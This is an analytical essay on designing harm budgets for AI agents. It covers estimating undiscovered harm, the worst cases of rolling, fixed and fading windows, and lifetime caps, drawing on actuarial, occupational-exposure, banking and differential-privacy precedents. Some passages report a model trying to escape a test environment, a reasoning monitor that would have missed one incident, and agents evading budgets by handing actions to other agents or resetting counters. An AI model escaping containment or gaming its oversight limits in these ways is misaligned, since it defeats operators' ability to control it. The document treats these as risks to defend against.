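The 30 per cent has to come from earlier weeks. Each row of the invented record below covers the harms caused in one week of the agent's work, and the operator assumes that all of them are known after four weeks.

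| Week of the acts | Known after 1 week | After 2 weeks | After 3 weeks | After 4 weeks | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 11 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 8 | 13 | 16 | not yet due | 20 |
| Third | 4 | 10 | not yet due | not yet due | 17 |
| Fourth | 6 | not yet due | not yet due | not yet due | 20 |

For acts in the first three weeks, the number of known harms doubled from 17 one week after the acts to 34 after two weeks. For acts in the first two weeks, it then rose by a third, from 24 after two weeks to 32 after three. For acts in the first week, it rose by a final quarter, from 16 after three weeks to 20 after four. Multiplying these increases (2 × 1.33 × 1.25) gives 3.33, so one week after the acts the operator normally knows of 1 ÷ 3.33, or 30 per cent, of the harms. Actuaries call this the chain-ladder method. The operator knows of 52 harms from the four weeks,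 but the estimated total is about 77, so nearly a third remain undiscovered.

The estimate for the latest week is rough. If the true total is 20 and each harm has a 30 per cent chance of being known, the known count will fall between 4 and 8 nearly four times in five, giving estimates from 13 to 27. If the known count is zero, the estimate is also zero, however many harms have yet to be discovered. With five harms in a week, there is a 17 per cent chance that the operator knows of none of them after seven days.

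The Bornhuetter–Ferguson method, which insurers use for recent periods, avoids that false zero by starting from an expected total. If the agent normally causes 15 harms a week and 70 per cent are still unknown after a week, the operator allows for 10.5 unseen harms even if it knows of none. It then adds the harms it learns of, so 6 known harms would give a total of 16.5. Expected charges can follow the same pattern. If nobody has complained about an invoice after a week, it needs only about 70 per cent of its original charge, because 30 per cent of wrong invoices would have been discovered by then. An operator that already uses expected charges should not add a separate estimate of unseen harm for the same actions, since that would count the harm twice.

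Both methods assume that harms are discovered at the same pace as before. A new audit breaks that assumption because it finds old harms sooner, which makes the latest week look worse than it was. Neither method can estimate a kind of harm that nobody has ever looked for. Anthropic's first search gave a count of three, and no calculation from that number could have shown that the search had left out some of the transcripts.

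### Limiting what the agent does before the evidence arrives

An operator can also limit how much the agent does while the results are unknown. In an opinion column for the trade site AdExchanger, *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?*, the media executive Evgeny Popov imagines an agent with a $200,000 advertising budget that moves $1,000 an hour into a new mix of channels. Sales figures good enough to judge the change take 48 hours to arrive, and by then the agent has committed $48,000 to a decision that nobody has assessed. Even those figures are only an estimate with a margin of error.

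Popov proposes a separate risk budget, which in his example lets the agent commit $12,000 to the new mix before it must show agreed evidence or get fresh approval. At $1,000 an hour, the agent would reach that limit after 12 hours and wait another 36 for the figures. At $250 an hour, it could keep spending until they arrived. The fastest acceptable rate of spending is the amount the operator is willing to leave unassessed divided by the delay in the evidence.

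A daily reset would undermine this limit because the agent could commit $12,000 on the first day and another $12,000 on the second before anyone had assessed either. In Popov's version, the allowance does not renew with time. If the evidence is late, the agent pauses, and it cannot restart the count by moving the money to a new channel or handing it to a second agent. He also does not count the agent's own confidence score as evidence.

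The figures are hypothetical, and the $48,000 spent on advertising isn't necessarily harm, since some or all of it may be well spent. But the calculation applies equally to an agent that changes prices or sends customers advice. The 48 hours is how long it takes to find out whether the decision was bad, not how long the damage would last. Popov notes that 48 hours is too short to tell whether advertising for a car or a mortgage, or a brand campaign, has worked. When evidence arrives that slowly, a fixed allowance could leave the agent idle for months.

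Discovering harm sooner would let the agent do more within the same limit. After hacking incidents involving Claude, Anthropic built a classifier that detects in real time when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Such monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, as Partnership on AI points out, and badly tuned alarms may overwhelm the people who answer them.

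Monitoring can also miss harm. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three main incidents, the real-time monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed one incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated.

Suppose an agent would cause 10 units of harm a day, and a live monitor blocks nine of them. If an audit finds the remaining harm after 20 days, 20 units will have built up unseen, compared with 200 without the monitor. The operator needs to keep the audit running even when the monitor reports few problems, because without it nothing limits how long the remaining harm stays hidden.

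## Calculating a window or half-life from persistence

Once an operator has estimated how long a kind of harm lasts, it can calculate how much of that harm a budget lets build up. The calculation is simplest if every charge equals the harm the action causes and enters the budget at the moment of the action, so that there is no delay from late discovery. The billing agent is again the example, with a cap, B, of 10 units and errors that last 30 days.

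### The average amount outstanding

The rule already used for average outstanding harm is an application of Little's law, a result in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. The average number of customers in a shop equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. For a budget, harms take the place of customers, and persistence takes the place of the visit:

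average outstanding harm = harm caused per day × mean persistence

The textbook form of this is L = λW, but L and W already stand for the harm limit and the window here, so stating it in words avoids confusion.

Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, proves the law by dividing the same area by the length of the period and by the number of arrivals. For harm, the area is measured in unit-days, where one unit-day is one unit of harm outstanding for one day. The agent that caused 10 units of harm a day for 30 days before its operator switched it off caused 300 units in total. Each lasted 30 days, so together they add up to 9,000 unit-days. Dividing by the 60 days of the whole episode gives an average of 150 units outstanding, and dividing by the 300 units gives a mean persistence of 30 days. The rate over the episode was 300 units in 60 days, or 5 a day, and multiplying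 that by the mean persistence again gives 150.

The result is exact for any finite period, even if harms arrive in bursts and end in any order. But it gives only an average, and in this episode outstanding harm peaked at 300 units, twice the average. If a log begins or ends while harm is outstanding, the law still holds, but it counts only the time inside the log, so a 30-day log can never show a mean persistence above 30 days.

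Harms of unequal size need a more general version, in which each action contributes its size multiplied by its duration. Suppose an agent causes one harm a day. Of every ten harms, nine are 1 unit and last 2 days, and one is 11 units and lasts 30 days. On average, 34.8 units are outstanding. Multiplying the average size (2 units) by the average duration (4.8 days) would give only 9.6, because it ignores the fact that the largest harm also lasts longest. Weighting each duration by the harm's charge, as before, gives a mean persistence of 17.4 days instead of 4.8.

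Harm may also persist longer when the agent causes more of it. Little describes a load test in which a server's queue grew long enough to slow the server down. Beyond about 18 requests a second, the server essentially dropped any additional requests. Human repair can fail in a similar way. If an audit can correct 10 billing errors a day and the agent makes 11, the backlog grows by one error a day and each new error waits longer than the last. A calculation with a fixed D works only while repairs keep up with new harm.

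### The most a budget can let build up

An operator with a harm limit needs to know the worst case as well as the average. Under a rolling window, no period of length W can contain more than B units of charges. All the harm outstanding at a given moment comes from the last D days, and the number of windows needed to cover those days is D/W, rounded up:

worst case, rolling window = B × (D/W, rounded up)

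Suppose each harm lasts 30 days and the cap is 10 units per window. With a one-day window, up to 300 units can be outstanding at once, because 30 windows fit into 30 days. A 30-day window limits this to 10 units. A window even slightly shorter than 30 days allows another 10. With a 29-day window, for example, the agent can cause 10 units of harm and then 10 more 29 days later, when the first 10 will last another day.

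Fixed windows are worse, because a period of D days can start near the end of one window and finish near the beginning of another. It can therefore touch one more window than it takes to cover it:

worst case, fixed windows = B × (D/W, rounded up, plus one)

Under a daily reset, the agent can cause 10 units of harm just before midnight, 10 on each of the next 29 days, and 10 just after the midnight that follows, for a total of 310 units. Under a fixed 30-day window, it can cause 10 units at the end of one window and 10 at the start of the next, so 20 units are outstanding for almost 30 days. Lengthening the window doesn't remove the doubling. With a calendar year as the window, the agent could still cause 10 units on 31 December and 10 more on 1 January.

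The table shows the worst cases for a cap of 10 units and harm that lasts 30 days. The last column gives the average harm outstanding if the agent steadily uses its whole budget.

| Window | Worst case, rolling | Worst case, fixed | Average at full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 300 | 310 | 300 |
| 7 days | 50 | 60 | 43 |
| 15 days | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 29 days | 20 | 30 | 10.3 |
| 30 days | 10 | 20 | 10 |
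| 60 days | 10 | 20 | 5 |

A fading counter has no boundary to exploit, but it does let the agent cause new harm as soon as old charges begin to lose weight. An agent that has been idle can use the whole cap at once. To stay at the cap after that, it can add charges at the rate the counter fades, which is 0.693 × B/h a day (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). Just before the first harm ends, everything the agent has done over D days is still outstanding:

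worst case, fading counter = B × (1 + 0.693 × D/h)

With a half-life of 30 days, the worst case is about 16.9 units. A half-life equal to the persistence is less strict than a rolling window of the same length, because the charge loses half its weight over those 30 days while the harm stays at full strength. The worst case falls to 13.5 units with a half-life of 60 days and 11.7 with 120, and longer half-lives bring it closer to 10 without reaching it.

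Fading counters are better suited to harm that itself fades, such as a wrong price list that fewer people consult each week. Let d be the half-life of the harm. If h is at least as long as d, each charge always weighs at least as much as the harm it stands for, so outstanding harm can't exceed B. If h is shorter, charges fade faster than the harm does. An agent that works steadily at its cap then pushes outstanding harm up towards:

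steady level, fading harm = B × d/h

This follows from Little's law too. The agent adds 0.693 × B/h units a day, and each unit of fading harm amounts to d/0.693 unit-days over its life. With a 30-day half-life for the harm and a one-day half-life for the counter, outstanding harm approaches 300 units, as it does with a daily reset.

### Trading the cap against the window

If outstanding harm must never exceed the harm limit, L, then its average can't exceed L either. By Little's law, if errors last D days on average, the agent's long-run rate of harm can be at most L/D per day under any kind of window. With a limit of 10 units and errors that last 30 days, that is 10 units every 30 days. The window and the cap determine how the agent can spread those 10 units over time.

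A daily window can stay within the limit if the operator cuts the cap to L × W/D, which is a third of a unit here. But a wrong bill counts as 1 unit, so the agent could never take an action with that charge, even after a year without an error. The low cap might still work if the charges are small. For example, the agent could send three invoices a day at an expected charge of 0.1 units each.

The formula L × W/D is exact for a rolling window only when D is a whole number of windows. For a 7-day window it gives a cap of 2.33 units, but covering 30 days takes five such windows, which would allow 11.7 units. That is more than the limit L of 10, so the cap has to be 2 units.

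The next table sets the cap for each counter so that outstanding harm never exceeds 10 units.

| Counter | Cap | Highest average rate per day | Wait after one charge uses the whole cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling, 1 day | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 day |
| Rolling, 7 days | 2 | 0.29 | 7 days |
| Rolling, 30 days | 10 | 0.33 | 30 days |
| Rolling, 60 days | 10 | 0.17 | 60 days |
| Fixed, 1 day | 0.32 | 0.32 | Up to 1 day |
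| Fixed, 30 days | 5 | 0.17 | Up to 30 days |
| Fading, half-life 30 days | 5.9 | 0.14 | 30 days before a charge of half the cap fits |

The 30-day rolling window allows an occasional action that uses 10 units, but for the next 30 days the agent must stop or ask. A fixed window of the same length halves both the largest possible action and the average rate, because the operator must allow for the doubling at the boundary. The fading counter allows the least harm on average, though the agent can do small amounts of harm again almost at once.

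An operator can start from the largest single charge it wants to permit. The shortest rolling window that allows it is D × (largest charge)/L, lengthened if necessary until a whole number of windows fits into D. If D is 30 days, L is 10 units and the largest charge is 2 units, this gives a 6-day window with a cap of 2 units. Five windows cover the 30 days, so outstanding harm stays within 10 units, and the agent never has to wait more than 6 days.

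If the errors really last 60 days, however, the worst case is 20 units under both the 6-day window and the 30-day window.

### When durations vary

Because durations vary, any practical window will drop some charges while the harm continues and keep others after the harm has ended. Little's law gives the average size of the first group if harm counts as entering it when the charge drops out:

uncounted harm = harm caused per day × share that outlasts W × mean time by which it outlasts W

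The product of the last two terms is the area under the survival curve beyond W. The table applies this to the ten incidents used for the earlier survival curve. The calculation assumes incidents of equal size, a rolling window and an agent that steadily uses its full cap of 10 units.

| Window | Harm caused per day | Average outstanding | Part no longer counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days (the median) | 1.25 | At least 21 | At least 14 |
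| 16.9 days (the lowest possible mean) | 0.59 | At least 10 | At least 4.3 |
| 30 days | 0.33 | At least 5.6 | At least 0.9 |
| 45 days (the longest observation) | 0.22 | At least 3.8 | Unknown |

If the window equals the true mean persistence, average outstanding harm at full use equals the cap. This suits an operator who cares about total harm over a year, but not one who wants outstanding harm to stay below the cap, because a quantity that averages 10 units will often be above 10. A window at the 90th percentile of persistence or higher is safer for that purpose, but the agent then has to do less. The 45-day window allows it about 38% as much harm per day as the 16.9-day window.

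A percentile can also give too short a window. Suppose nine harms in ten last 10 days and the tenth lasts 210. The 90th percentile is 10 days, but the mean is 30. With a 10-day window and a cap of 10 units, the agent can cause one unit of harm a day. At that rate, an average of 30 units would be outstanding, and the counter would omit 20 of them. An operator should therefore set the window to at least the longer of the percentile and the mean. Even a 30-day window would not guarantee that outstanding harm stays within 10 units. If the agent made a one-unit error every three days and the long harms came at random, more than 10 units would be outstanding about 40 per cent of the time. Only a 210-day window keeps the worst case at 10 units, but it allows a seventh as much harm per day as the 30-day window.

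### Workplace limits on chemicals

Occupational hygienists have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The usual exposure limit applies to an average over an eight-hour day, but a worker who breathes in a solvent still has some of it in the blood after the shift ends. How much remains the next morning depends on the solvent's biological half-life, the time the body takes to remove half of it. *567 Notes Sampling Strategies* (2015), a set of teaching notes from the University of British Columbia, credits Roach's papers of 1966 and 1977 with basing the length of an air sample on how the amount in the body varies. The notes compare the body to an instrument that averages exponentially, as a fading counter does, and contrast this with a filter that averages over the whole sampling period.

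Saltzman (1996), in *Assessment of Health Effects of Fluctuating Concentrations Using Simplified Pharmacokinetic Algorithms*, used this idea to keep a running estimate of the level inside the body. After each air reading, the estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the new outside concentration. That fraction is 1 − e^(−0.693 × averaging time/half-life), which is about 15 per cent for hourly readings of carbon monoxide with a half-life of 4.2 hours.

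Saltzman applied the method to three invented patterns of carbon monoxide, each averaging 9 parts per million over eight hours, the limit set by the US Environmental Protection Agency. For a worker coming from clean air, the internal levels peaked at 6.6, 7.2 and 8.1 on the same scale. For a worker who had long been breathing 9 parts per million, the peaks were 9.0, 10.3 and 10.5. A fixed eight-hour average is the same in all six cases because it ignores the order of the readings and everything before the first one. Saltzman also fitted the method to blood samples from rabbits that breathed varying amounts of carbon monoxide, with adequate results.

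In this work, the averaging time and the half-life serve different purposes. Saltzman found that averaging air measurements over less than a quarter of the half-life loses no biologically important information. The half-life determines how long past exposure continues to count. By analogy, if the counter's half-life is a day, an operator could enter charges in batches every six hours, but that interval wouldn't determine how long a charge should count against the budget.

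Long shifts leave the body fewer hours to clear a substance. In 1975 Brief and Scala proposed a simple proportional rule that lowers the exposure limit to account for both the longer exposure and the shorter recovery. Andersen, MacNaughton and colleagues recount in *Adjusting Exposure Limits for Long and Short Exposure Periods* (1987) that Brief and Scala meant the rule to serve until experience allowed a more detailed model. A committee still recommended it in the Health Council of the Netherlands' *Adjustment of occupational exposure limits in case of unusual work schedules* (2001).

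Hickey and Reist (1977), in *Application of occupational exposure limits to unusual work schedules*, used a substance's half-life to calculate the air concentration at which an unusual schedule would produce the same peak amount in the body as five eight-hour days. If the half-life is under an hour, the limit doesn't change, because the amount in the body peaks within a normal shift. If the half-life is very long, only the total hours matter. Between these extremes, the schedule matters a good deal, and in the worst case the limit falls to 84 per cent of normal for four 10-hour days, 75 per cent for three 12-hour days and 54 per cent for a single 40-hour shift. Hickey and Reist advise using these worst-case figures when the half-life is unknown.

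They considered matching the average amount in the body instead, but that average depends only on the total hours of exposure, so any two schedules with the same weekly hours would get the same limit. Little's law likewise gives the average from the rate alone, whereas timing matters in the worst-case formulas.

Hickey and Reist also show that an eight-hour average permits 16 times the normal concentration if the whole exposure happens in 30 minutes. For a substance with a half-life of four hours, their model permits only nine times. They compared the model with several published experiments on volunteers. In one, people reached the same level of carbon monoxide in the blood after 8 hours at 100 parts per million, 2.6 hours at 200 and 0.9 hours at 494. For those durations, the model predicted concentrations of 100, 200 and 490. A simple running total of concentration multiplied by time would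 have given very different results, 800, 520 and 445, even though the burdens were equal. Hickey and Reist wanted many more such comparisons before settling where the model is valid.

Andersen and colleagues argue that the peak is usually the wrong thing to match, because damage from most industrial vapours depends on the concentration in the tissue multiplied by time. For irritants, they recommend a ceiling on the concentration at any moment, however long the shift. For substances with half-lives above about 400 hours, they recommend limiting the total dose, so a limit of 1 milligram per cubic metre for an eight-hour shift becomes 0.67 for a 12-hour one.

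An agent's operator has to make the same choice. If 300 wrong bills at once would overwhelm the support staff, the peak matters and the worst-case formulas apply. If each wrong bill costs the customer a little every day, the number of unit-days matters, and it is the same whether the errors happen all at once or are spread out.

The comparison fails in three ways. The body starts to remove a substance even if nobody notices it, whereas a wrong bill usually stays wrong until somebody finds and corrects it. The body also removes a roughly constant share per hour, which is why half-lives work, but a deleted database may stay completely missing until it is restored. A rolling window fits that kind of harm better than a half-life does. Researchers can also measure carbon monoxide in blood, but there are no comparable measurements of how agents' harms fade.

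Even for chemicals, a single half-life is a simplification. Saltzman lists lead's half-life as 25 to 40 days in soft tissue and 20 years in bone, so a counter based only on the first figure would miss most of the long-term burden. Andersen and colleagues show in rats that high concentrations of styrene, a solvent, saturate the body's capacity to break it down. Similarly, D can lengthen when a repair team has more work than it can handle.

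### Bank rules and the time needed to exit

Banks that trade in financial markets must hold capital against possible losses. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for bank supervision, ties the calculation to how long it would take to exit each position. The Bank for International Settlements defines this "liquidity horizon" as the time assumed necessary to sell or hedge a position in a stressed market without materially moving prices. According to the European Banking Authority's *Draft RTS on Liquidity Horizons for the IMA* (2020), earlier standards assumed a uniform 10 days.

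The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets the horizon at 10 days for the share prices of large companies and 20 for those of small ones. For credit spreads, it sets 40 days for companies with good ratings and 60 for those with poor ratings, and it sets 120 for the volatility of credit spreads. (A credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays for the risk of default.) A bank can lengthen these periods with its supervisor's approval but can shorten them only if the instrument matures sooner. It must then round the maturity up to the next permitted horizon, so an instrument that matures in 30 days gets a 40-day horizon.

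Banks must recalculate the risk every day, even for positions with a 120-day horizon. An agent's counter can likewise update after every action while each charge stays on it for months. The Basel Committee also requires banks to calibrate their loss estimates to the worst 12 months in a record that goes back at least to 2007. An operator could similarly base D on repair times from its busiest weeks, when the same staff have to handle several incidents at once.

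These rules are a precedent for using different periods for different exposures, with minimums that a firm can't reduce for convenience. They are weaker evidence for any particular length, because the horizons are regulatory assumptions applied to broad categories. A bank also knows what it holds today and uses the horizon to estimate how much more it could lose before it gets out. An operator has no complete list of the harm still outstanding, so a budget window counts past charges instead. And a bank can end its exposure by selling the position, but an operator has no equivalent way to end the exposure from a leaked customer list.

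Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, examine the comparison between bank capital and agents' harm more generally in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper that gives their own views. They argue that capital works because it is measured in the same unit as the losses it covers, so a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss wherever the loss occurs. An agent can expose a customer's record, misdirect a payment and break a rule in one session, and they see no defensible exchange rate between the three. In their view, choosing a rate hides a value judgement inside a constant. The objection applies to any harm budget that adds up unlike harms, even if its window is correct.

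Nagaraj and Lee also point out that holding capital against losses relies on later income to replace them. A bank can rebuild its reserves after a bad quarter, but reserves cannot retrieve data that someone has copied. The window formulas have a similar limit because they only work if every harm ends after some finite time D.

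## Budgeting for harm that never ends

Some harm never ends. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong company, the operator can ask the recipient to delete it but can't be sure every copy is gone. Such harm has infinite persistence. If even a small share of an agent's harm is permanent, the mean persistence is infinite too, and Little's law gives no steady level for outstanding harm.

Suppose 5 per cent of an agent's harm is permanent and the agent uses its full cap of 10 units every day. It then adds half a unit of permanent harm a day, or 182.5 units a year. With a cap of 10 units per 30 days, it adds about 6 a year. In general:

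permanent harm added per day = permanent share × B/W

| Window, with a cap of 10 units | Permanent harm added per year | Time to reach 50 permanent units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 182.5 | 100 days |
| 30 days | 6.1 | About 8 years |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 100 years |

A longer window or a fading counter slows the growth of permanent harm but doesn't stop it. If the counter has a half-life of 30 days, the agent could still add about 4 units of permanent harm a year. An operator that plans to retire the agent after three years may accept slow growth, but the harm remains after the agent is retired, and the next agent adds to it.

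When some harms are permanent, the survival curve in incident records, which shows the share of harms still continuing over time, levels off above zero. The curve may also level off because the harms last longer than the period the records cover. The distinction rarely matters for a budget, because a harm that outlasts all of the operator's plans needs the same treatment as a permanent one.

An operator can give permanent harm a budget that never resets, count each action's whole expected future loss against the budget at the outset, or require separate approval for every action that could do permanent harm.

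### A lifetime budget

With a lifetime budget, the permanent part of each charge goes into a separate account that never resets, and the rest goes into an ordinary window. If the operator above set a lifetime cap of 50 units, the agent would use it up in 100 days. To make the cap last five years, the agent would have to cause permanent harm at about an eighteenth of that pace. The operator therefore has to accept either an agent that is much more cautious from the first day or one that stops early. Harm done in the first months also leaves less of the budget for later work that may be more valuable.

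The best-developed theory of such a budget comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about one person in it. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, explains the idea with a survey method from 1965. Each person asked an embarrassing yes-or-no question secretly flips a coin. They answer truthfully if it lands heads, and otherwise flip again and let the second flip choose the answer. A person then gives the true answer 75 per cent of the time, so a single yes is weak evidence of that person's true answer. The researcher can still estimate the share for the whole group. If 40 per cent say yes, the true share is about 30 per cent.

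A yes is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no. The privacy loss, written ε (epsilon), is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 1.1 here. More generally, a method has a privacy loss of ε if, for every possible result:

probability with a person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The same limit applies with the two probabilities swapped. Many systems also allow a very small extra probability, δ, to cover rare exceptions. When ε is 0, the result reveals nothing about the person. When ε is 1, the person's data can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely, and when ε is 5, up to 148 times as likely.

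Losses from repeated releases add up because the probabilities multiply. If the same person answers again the next day with new coin flips, two yeses are nine times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes, and the total loss is 2.2. An observer who relies on one answer will be right 75 per cent of the time, but one who takes the majority of 21 daily answers will be right 99.4 per cent of the time. No day's loss exceeds a daily budget of 1.1, even though the total over the 21 days is 23.

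That total is a worst case. The answers reveal less if the observer can't tell which ones came from the same person, or if each is about a different fact.

### Apple's daily renewal

In June 2016 Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to collect some data from its customers' devices, with each device adding random noise before sending anything. Apple did not publish its values of ε, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked them out from the program code and experiments. They found that the software topped up a separate budget for each type of data every day.

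| Type of data | Loss per record | Records added to the budget each day | Loss allowed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links to content inside apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The link feature did not seem to work on Macs yet, so the actual maximum there was 6 a day. On iPhones with iOS 10.1.1 it was 14, because the settings allowed only one new word. Unused budget also carried over, so someone who used no emoji for 20 days and then used emoji in ten languages could lose 10 on each of the next two days.

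Every record stayed within limits that researchers commonly use, but the lifetime total had no limit. At 16 a day, it could reach 5,840 in a year. Tang and colleagues asked Apple to publish the rate of loss, let users adjust it, and set sensible defaults for each day and for the device's lifetime.

Apple disagreed with much of the analysis, including how far it could link data to a particular person, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's 'differential privacy' still collects too much specific data, study says*. The company said the researchers had simply added up the values for different types of data on the assumption that someone could piece the data together. It also pointed out that users must opt in, that it limits how long it stores the data, and that it doesn't accept IP addresses.

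Apple's reply is a fair argument about how likely the worst case is. The digital rights group Access Now judged in *Differential privacy, part 3* that the system protected users well in practice, because the reports carried no identifiers and Apple analysed them only in bulk. But it also noted that a later Apple paper did not refute the finding of unlimited loss in the long run. Similarly, renewing an agent's harm budget daily may be tolerable if something else prevents the harms from combining, but then that other safeguard provides the protection, not the budget.

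The size of ε also needs care, because the same ε can mean quite different practical risks. Cyffers points out that if a person reports one of 3,790 emoji using a version of the coin method with an ε of 1.1, the answer is a random wrong emoji 99.92 per cent of the time. Reporting the true emoji 75 per cent of the time takes an ε of about 9.3. Repeated losses still add up, whatever the practical risk of a given ε.

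Apple's later *Differential Privacy Overview*, which describes iOS 11, gives an ε of 4 for each emoji record and allows one record a day. That daily loss is four times what Tang and colleagues found. The overview says that many observations of one user could in theory reveal that user's activity, but it states no lifetime cap. According to Imperial College London, Andrea Gadotti and colleagues showed in 2022 how an attacker with one user's noisy reports could work out which group of items the user prefers. The attacker would need to know which reports came from the same user, and Apple says it does not link them. In 2025 Apple described extending differential privacy to features such as Genmoji, which makes custom emoji, but gave no ε or lifetime limit for them.

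Periodic budgets remain common elsewhere. The privacy blogger Ted lists several, including one for Environmental Insights Explorer, which publishes travel statistics using an ε of 2 per person per week. *Your bids are showing* (Ravi, 2026) proposes a longer period for data on the prices at which Texas power plants offer electricity. The noise protects everything a generating unit offers in a calendar year, with an ε of 10. The privacy loss therefore doesn't build up day by day within the year, but it could still reach 50 over five years.

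### Letting old data lose protection

Andersson, Pagh and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration*, criticise budget renewals because, in the worst case, each renewal allows the full loss again, for example if a system reuses old data. They study a running count, such as the number of visits to a website, and let the protection of each visit weaken as it gets older. The loss for a record of age d is:

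privacy loss = ε × g(d)

Here g is a function that never decreases. In the simplest version, g(d) equals d. If ε is 0.1 and the system publishes a count each day, the loss for one visit can reach 1 after 10 days and 10 after 100. In another version, the loss grows with the logarithm of age, so each doubling of the age adds about the same amount. The published counts can be more accurate because the protection is weaker.

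This approach assumes that information becomes less sensitive with time. Andersson and colleagues give the example of a visit to a website, which may matter more a minute later than a week later. A leaked delivery slot also becomes less sensitive, but a date of birth or a medical diagnosis does not. Expiration doesn't undo any loss either. The function determines how much more the system may reveal about old data, whereas a reset sets the counter to zero although the old loss remains. An operator could use such a schedule for an agent's leaks only if it had evidence that the harm from each kind of leak declines.

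### Charging for the future in advance

Radioactive material that a worker inhales or swallows can irradiate the body for years. Radiation safety officers count the entire future dose, called the "committed dose", in the year of the intake, rather than measuring what remains each year. ICRPaedia's *Committed effective dose* (2019), a glossary entry based on the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), sets the period at 50 years for adults and up to age 70 for children. The calculation multiplies the dose to each organ by a weighting factor and adds up the results.

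The officer multiplies the estimated intake by a coefficient. The ICRP provides one for each radioactive substance, chemical form, route into the body and age group, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2013). The same method gives a limit on intake, which the European Nuclear Society's *Annual limit on intake* defines as the yearly intake that gives a committed dose equal to the dose limit.

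Suppose a worker may receive a radiation dose of 20 millisieverts a year and takes in radioactive material that will deliver 12 over the next 50 years. The officer counts all 12 against this year's limit, which leaves 8 for the rest of the year. When the count resets to zero in January, the material is still irradiating the worker, but none of that dose is missing from the record because the previous year's count already included it.

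But it does not limit the lifetime total. A worker who reached the limit in each of 40 years would accumulate 800 millisieverts. An operator who set a yearly cap on an agent's fully charged permanent harm would have the same problem.

Suppose that leaking one customer's record causes an expected loss of $2 in the first year. The total loss is $10 if the yearly loss then falls by a fifth each year, and $100 if it stays at $2 for 50 years. The table shows how many records an agent could leak in a year under a cap of $1,000.

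| Loss included in the charge | Charge per record | Records the agent could leak per year |
|---|---|---|
| First year only | $2 | 500 |
| All years, falling by a fifth each year | $10 | 100 |
| 50 years, no decline | $100 | 10 |

Charging in advance makes the agent much more cautious, but even at $100 the number of leaked records grows by up to 10 a year. The result also depends heavily on a forecast that nobody can check for decades. If the loss never declined and the operator set no final year, the charge would be infinite and the agent could never take the action.

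Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a related way to price what an agent does. Before each action with outside effects, software compares it with a safe alternative, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email:

price = risk of loss if the agent acts − risk of loss if it takes the safe alternative

A contract fixes the alternative beforehand, so the operator can't pick one later to make the action's added risk look smaller. Chen's main formula for risk is (1/γ) × ln(average of e^(γ × loss)), which gives large losses extra weight. If an action has a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 units and the safe alternative loses nothing, the expected loss is 10 units. The formula gives an added risk of 17 units if γ is 0.001 and 181 if γ is 0.005. The operator's choice of γ therefore matters about as much as its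 estimate of the odds.

The agent starts with a fixed budget that never refills, and each action deducts a cautious estimate of its risk. Chen proves that the actions' total risk can't exceed the starting budget if the estimates are high enough. The proof limits the risk the agent takes, not the loss that follows, so an unlucky agent can stay within its budget and still cause a loss larger than the budget.

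Committed dose is a firmer basis for a charge than this kind of price. A known intake of radioactive material will deliver a dose, and the ICRP's coefficients give a common method for estimating it. No one has published such coefficients for an agent's actions, and correcting the charge after one large loss could use up the whole lifetime cap.

### Approving each action separately

Some permanent harms, such as publishing a company's entire customer database, are too large to average with anything else, even when they are unlikely. The operator can require a person's approval for every action that risks one, no matter how much of the budget remains.

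The reviewer's workload depends on how often the agent has to ask. If an agent takes 500 actions a day and 2 per cent of them could do permanent harm, somebody must review 10 requests a day. If the share is 20 per cent, the reviewer gets 100 requests and will probably stop reading them closely. Even occasional requests may get too little attention, since the programmers in Anthropic's test refused few of the dangerous commands they saw. It may help to show the reviewer what would be permanently lost and what the agent could safely do instead.

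Approval doesn't limit the total either. If a manager approves one action each working day, and each action carries a permanent charge of 1 unit, the total grows by about 250 units a year. The operator should therefore enter approved actions in the lifetime account as well.

### What the lifetime belongs to

A lifetime budget lasts only as long as whatever it belongs to. If the operator caps each agent at 50 units of permanent harm and replaces the agent every six months, the agents can do up to 100 units a year. Ten copies, each with its own budget, could do up to 500 units before the first replacement. The operator would also have to decide whether an agent with an updated model is still the same agent.

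None of this matters if the budget belongs to the dataset or person exposed. If one agent leaks part of a customer's file in March and its successor leaks more in September, both leaks count against the customer's budget. Chen similarly requires that the account of an agent's actions not reset when the agent opens a new session, relabels an action or passes it to another agent, and warns that simple designs allow such resets by default. If the amount deducted for each disclosure depends on the running total, the agent also gains nothing by splitting one large disclosure into a thousand small ones. But Chen's example of an account includes a rolling time window, which an operator would have to leave out for permanent harm.

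Apple stored its budgets on the device, so somebody with a phone and a laptop would presumably have had two, and a third after buying a new phone. Access Now found that Google Chrome's budgets were permanent, with a total ε of 4.39 for most types of report and 7.78 for the rest. But each budget covered only repeated reports of the same value for one type of report. When a website showed a banner and the user dismissed it, Chrome could report the site twice under separate budgets. Apple refilled its budgets but grouped related data, so all emoji reports shared one budget. A lifetime budget needs to be permanent and to cover related data together.

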